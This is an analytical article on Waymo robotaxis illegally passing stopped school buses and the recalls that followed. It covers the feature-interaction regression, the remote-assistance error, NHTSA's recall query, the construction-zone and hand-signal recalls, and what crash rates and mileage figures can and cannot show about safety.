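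Waymo's own monitoring found a case, also on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. The company later identified this as the first case. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often and traced the behaviour to the August release. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to correct it without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. In the corrected software, keeping out of the way of other vehicles no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions.

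### Why the failure was hard to foresee

Software engineers call this kind of failure a regression, which means that an update breaks something that used to work. Both of the features involved were sensible. A car should make way for a bus that wants to leave, and a car that predicts other drivers' intentions better should be safer. In simplified form, Waymo's account amounts to this:

| Prediction method | Feature that makes way for buses | Car waiting at a stopped school bus |
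|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | Stays |
| Old | On | Stays |
| New | Off | Stays |
| New | On | Sometimes drives on |

Engineers testing the new prediction method alone would compare its predictions with what road users did next, and it might well score better than the old method. Any earlier tests of the older feature would have used the old predictions. The fault could appear only in a test that combined the two at a stopped bus and ran long enough for the software to classify the car as being in the way.

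A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, or 19,900 pairs for 200 features, and each pair may behave differently in different traffic. Developers therefore run the whole system through large collections of simulated and recorded situations. This tests all the features together, but only in the situations someone has included. Wendy Ju, an expert on human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech quoted by The Verge Today, similarly said that without some idea of everything that might happen, "it's hard to know what to design around".

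That defence is weaker here than it would be for a more unusual event, because stopped school buses are common and the correct behaviour is simple to state. Nobody could have been expected to guess this particular combination of features, but a manufacturer can test every release on a large set of school-bus encounters without knowing in advance what might go wrong. Waymo did not explain in the recall report what tests the August release had passed.

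The recall report also does not identify which parts of the software are learned. Waymo's researchers have published several neural networks that predict how road users will move, including Wayformer (2022) and MotionLM (2023). MotionLM predicts the paths of several road users together, one short step at a time, much as a language model predicts a sentence word by word. The prediction method that changed in August was therefore probably learned, although research papers do not establish what runs in the cars. The feature that makes way for buses could be a handwritten rule, a learned preference or a mixture.

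If both instructions were handwritten, an engineer could fix the problem by putting "wait for the school bus" above "make way" and checking that the order always holds. If the preference was learned, developers would have to retrain the model on examples, and the correction might not carry over to buses or streets unlike those in the examples.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher whose doubts about test mileage came up earlier, does not accept that Waymo's explanation covers all the incidents. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car neither stopped nor visibly slowed, so the fault can't have been a decision to proceed after starting to yield. If Koopman has read the videos correctly, there was at least one other fault, perhaps in recognising the bus or its signals. Waymo's update also changed other behaviour around school buses, which is consistent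 with a further fault. Koopman also suspects that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensors to driving, but he offers this as speculation.

### Prediction errors in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 also involved a bad prediction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's system had detected the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, so it had far more distance than it needed to stop.

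Each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the previous class to predict her path. Software estimates the speed of an object from at least two positions:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The system could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it relied on an assumption for the object's class, for example that an unknown object stands still or that a vehicle keeps to its lane. The software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way, although a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, enough to cross two lanes.

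Each decision here also had a reason. Bicycles move and parked objects don't, so when the software reclassifies an object, it should predict its movement again. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

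Uber's software had never been able to properly handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, because it made no allowance for them. More testing with pedestrians could have revealed this at any time. Waymo says a particular release introduced its fault, so even a perfect record at school buses in the summer would have given no warning of it.

### More violations in Austin

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so these failures are best documented there. In a 20 November 2025 letter, the Austin Independent School District listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. In one incident, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

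The district said that five of the 19 violations happened in November, after Waymo reported updating its software. The letter came only three days after the update reached the last car, so some of those five may have involved cars still running the old version. That cannot explain violations after the letter, when every car had the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Excluding school holidays, that is roughly one violation a week both before and after the letter. There were too few violations to measure any improvement precisely, but the update did not completely fix the problem.

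On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had stopped driving at school times, had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall in December but declined to suspend its service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses. In a later statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo said it had also worked with the district to collect data on buses' light patterns in different conditions.

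Koopman argues that Waymo should have narrowed its operating domain after the first few incidents. The district publishes its bus stops and their times, and it has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the cars could have kept away from most loading buses. Koopman also suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. A car would still have to recognise the bus but would no longer need to read its signals correctly, though it would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus.

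Suspending the service also carries a risk, because many of Waymo's passengers would travel in cars driven by people, who also pass stopped school buses. Austin recorded more than 7,000 violations, nearly all by human drivers. Settling the matter would require comparing the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which each kind of driver fails to wait. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but no figure appears to have become public.

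### A question to a worker in Michigan

When a Waymo car's software flags a situation as uncertain, it can send a question to a worker at a remote centre, who gives information or advice but does not steer. This remote assistance is a form of human control, but it differs from the safety driver's role in Tempe because the worker does not watch the car continuously and depends on the software to flag uncertain situations.

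That part of the system worked on the morning of 12 January 2026. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching an oncoming school bus on a four-lane Austin street in clear weather. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

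It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the driver behind followed. Four other drivers had already passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped and before the worker answered. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer. The picture may have been poor or late, or the worker may have been hurried. The worker may also have inferred from the vehicles driving past that the bus was not loading. These problems would need different fixes, so it is too early to blame carelessness.

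The arithmetic shows how much depends on the answer. Let u be the chance that a car asks for help at a stopped bus, e the chance that the worker wrongly clears it to go, and s the chance that the car goes wrongly when it does not ask. The chance of an illegal pass is

u · e + (1 − u) · s

If the car asked the workers every time and they were wrong 1% of the time, it would pass one stopped bus in 100, however good its own software was. Asking more often makes the car safer only if the workers are right more often than the software would have been.

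A mistaken "no" is also much more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it may send the car past children crossing the road rather than make it wait for a minute or so. Waymo could therefore require more evidence before accepting a "no", for example from a second worker. If two workers each erred independently 1% of the time, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But they would see the same pictures, so a poor picture could mislead both. Under a stricter design, a worker could tell the car to stay but could not tell it to pass a vehicle that might be a loading school bus. The automatic fallbacks on the taxiing aircraft follow similar logic, since a monitor can always slow the aircraft down.

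In its letter of 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo what role remote assistance workers played at stopped buses and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use such workers.

### A federal review of the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query (RQ26006) to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and why cars kept passing stopped buses. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

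Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports local counts of 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. NHTSA is withholding its own total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The post also quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March".

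The periods before and after the fix differ in length, so a majority of incidents after it does not show that it failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the later period contains about 36 school weeks. If cars passed two buses a week before the fix and one every two weeks after it, each period would have 18 incidents, even though the fix had prevented three-quarters of the violations. A small majority after the fix would therefore be compatible with either a large improvement or none.

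Waymo's reply makes the first reading harder to defend. If there were no violations from April onwards, the later incidents all fell within about 15 school weeks. For them to outnumber the incidents of the first nine weeks, the weekly rate must have stayed above 60% of its earlier level, so the November fix would have prevented less than 40% of the violations. In that case, something Waymo did in the spring helped more than the fix it filed as the remedy.

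The absence of citations is still evidence of improvement. Austin had been recording about one violation a week. At that rate, the chance of recording no violations in 20 school weeks would be e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. Either the cars, their routes or the reporting must have changed. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many school districts have no cameras on their buses. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can compare the citations covered by Waymo's statement with the incidents NHTSA counts.

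### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo had similar trouble with road works. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

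California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety because workers were present. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company filed a recall on 19 November covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

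Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a collision occurred after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. The production cars described earlier kept a road sign in memory after it disappeared from view, but an officer's instruction is harder to store because the officer may change it while out of sight. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

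The freeway ban shows that a company can control a hazard without understanding the fault behind it. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, no matter which learned component would have misread the cones. Waymo can restrict where its cars drive within hours because it owns all of them, whereas a company that sells cars would have to persuade or compel its customers. The restriction has drawbacks for passengers and the company, and it works only for hazards with a known location, such as freeways, and not for a police officer, who may appear at any junction.

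### What crash rates leave out

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its crash record. In December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This is the same claim as the 92% reduction mentioned in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, because one-twelfth is about 8%. By September 2026, the company was also claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

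These are Waymo's calculations, but outsiders can partly check them because federal rules require companies to report crashes. According to BGR, a March 2025 review by the technology site Ars Technica attributed the vast majority of Waymo's reported crashes to human drivers. A 2024 study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo covered insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and reported 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than with human drivers. Waymo helped write the study, so it was not fully independent. Together, the evidence makes it likely that the cars crash much less often than people do.

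None of the known cases of passing a stopped school bus led to a collision, so they have not affected that record. The 12 citations in the recall report span about seven weeks, in which the fleet would have driven some 14 million miles, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Because a failure that rare, and so far harmless, has no visible effect on a crash rate, a fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still be worse than they are at stopping for school buses.

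Koopman thinks this was the case in Austin. He counts 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, and estimates about one per 100 for human drivers. This comparison overstates the gap because Waymo's cars drive much more. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles come to 1,000 miles per car each week, around four times what a typical American car covers. Per mile, Waymo's rate is therefore about three times the human rate rather than 12 times. This estimate is rough because it depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus, but it does not support Waymo's belief that its cars handled these encounters better than people.

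According to the district, about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Each person learns separately, whereas every Waymo car runs much the same software. This spread the fault through the fleet, but it also means that a fix prompted by one car's citation should in principle correct them all.

Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Taken literally, that standard would keep a fleet off the road even if the fleet prevented hundreds of injuries and was only slightly worse than such a driver in one rare situation. The standard is more persuasive for situations that are easy to describe and avoidable. A good average safety record is a poor reason to accept a risk to children that the company could remove by changing routes during two periods on school days.

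On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A crash rate counts this as one minor injury whether or not a careful driver would already have slowed down.

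The public may not learn the answer from Waymo. NHTSA asked the company to explain the car's decisions and to state where any remote workers were and how long their connection was delayed, but the answers are blank in the published copy of Waymo's response.

### How long a release lasts

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made them drive past stopped school buses, so none of those miles were driven with that release. Koopman points out that most of the mileage Waymo cites comes from earlier versions of its software.

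At two million miles a week, Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles without a death would take

275 / 2 = 137.5 weeks

or more than two and a half years. Waymo began to replace the August release after 11 weeks. In that time, the fleet could have driven about 22 million miles. By the rule of three, 22 million miles without a death would show only that the fatality rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate.

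Mileage from before an update still provides some evidence about the new release. To rely on it, a manufacturer has to argue that a change in one part will not affect the others. That assumption failed in the school-bus case, where the fault came from an old feature whose own behaviour had not changed.

A larger fleet would gather evidence faster. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At 1,000 miles a week each, they would cover 275 million miles in about 14 weeks, not much longer than the August release lasted. But a fault like this one would be on 20,000 cars during those weeks.

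Manufacturers can limit that exposure by giving a new release to a few cars first, but a few cars may take a long time to reveal a rare fault. If 1% of a fleet of 2,000 cars had received the August release, those 20 cars would have driven 20,000 miles a week. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, the first would have taken about 60 weeks on average. Waymo can find uncited cases through its own monitoring, as it did on 22 September, and staged encounters with buses could reveal such a fault in days. Both methods depend on someone deciding beforehand to check how the cars behave around school buses.
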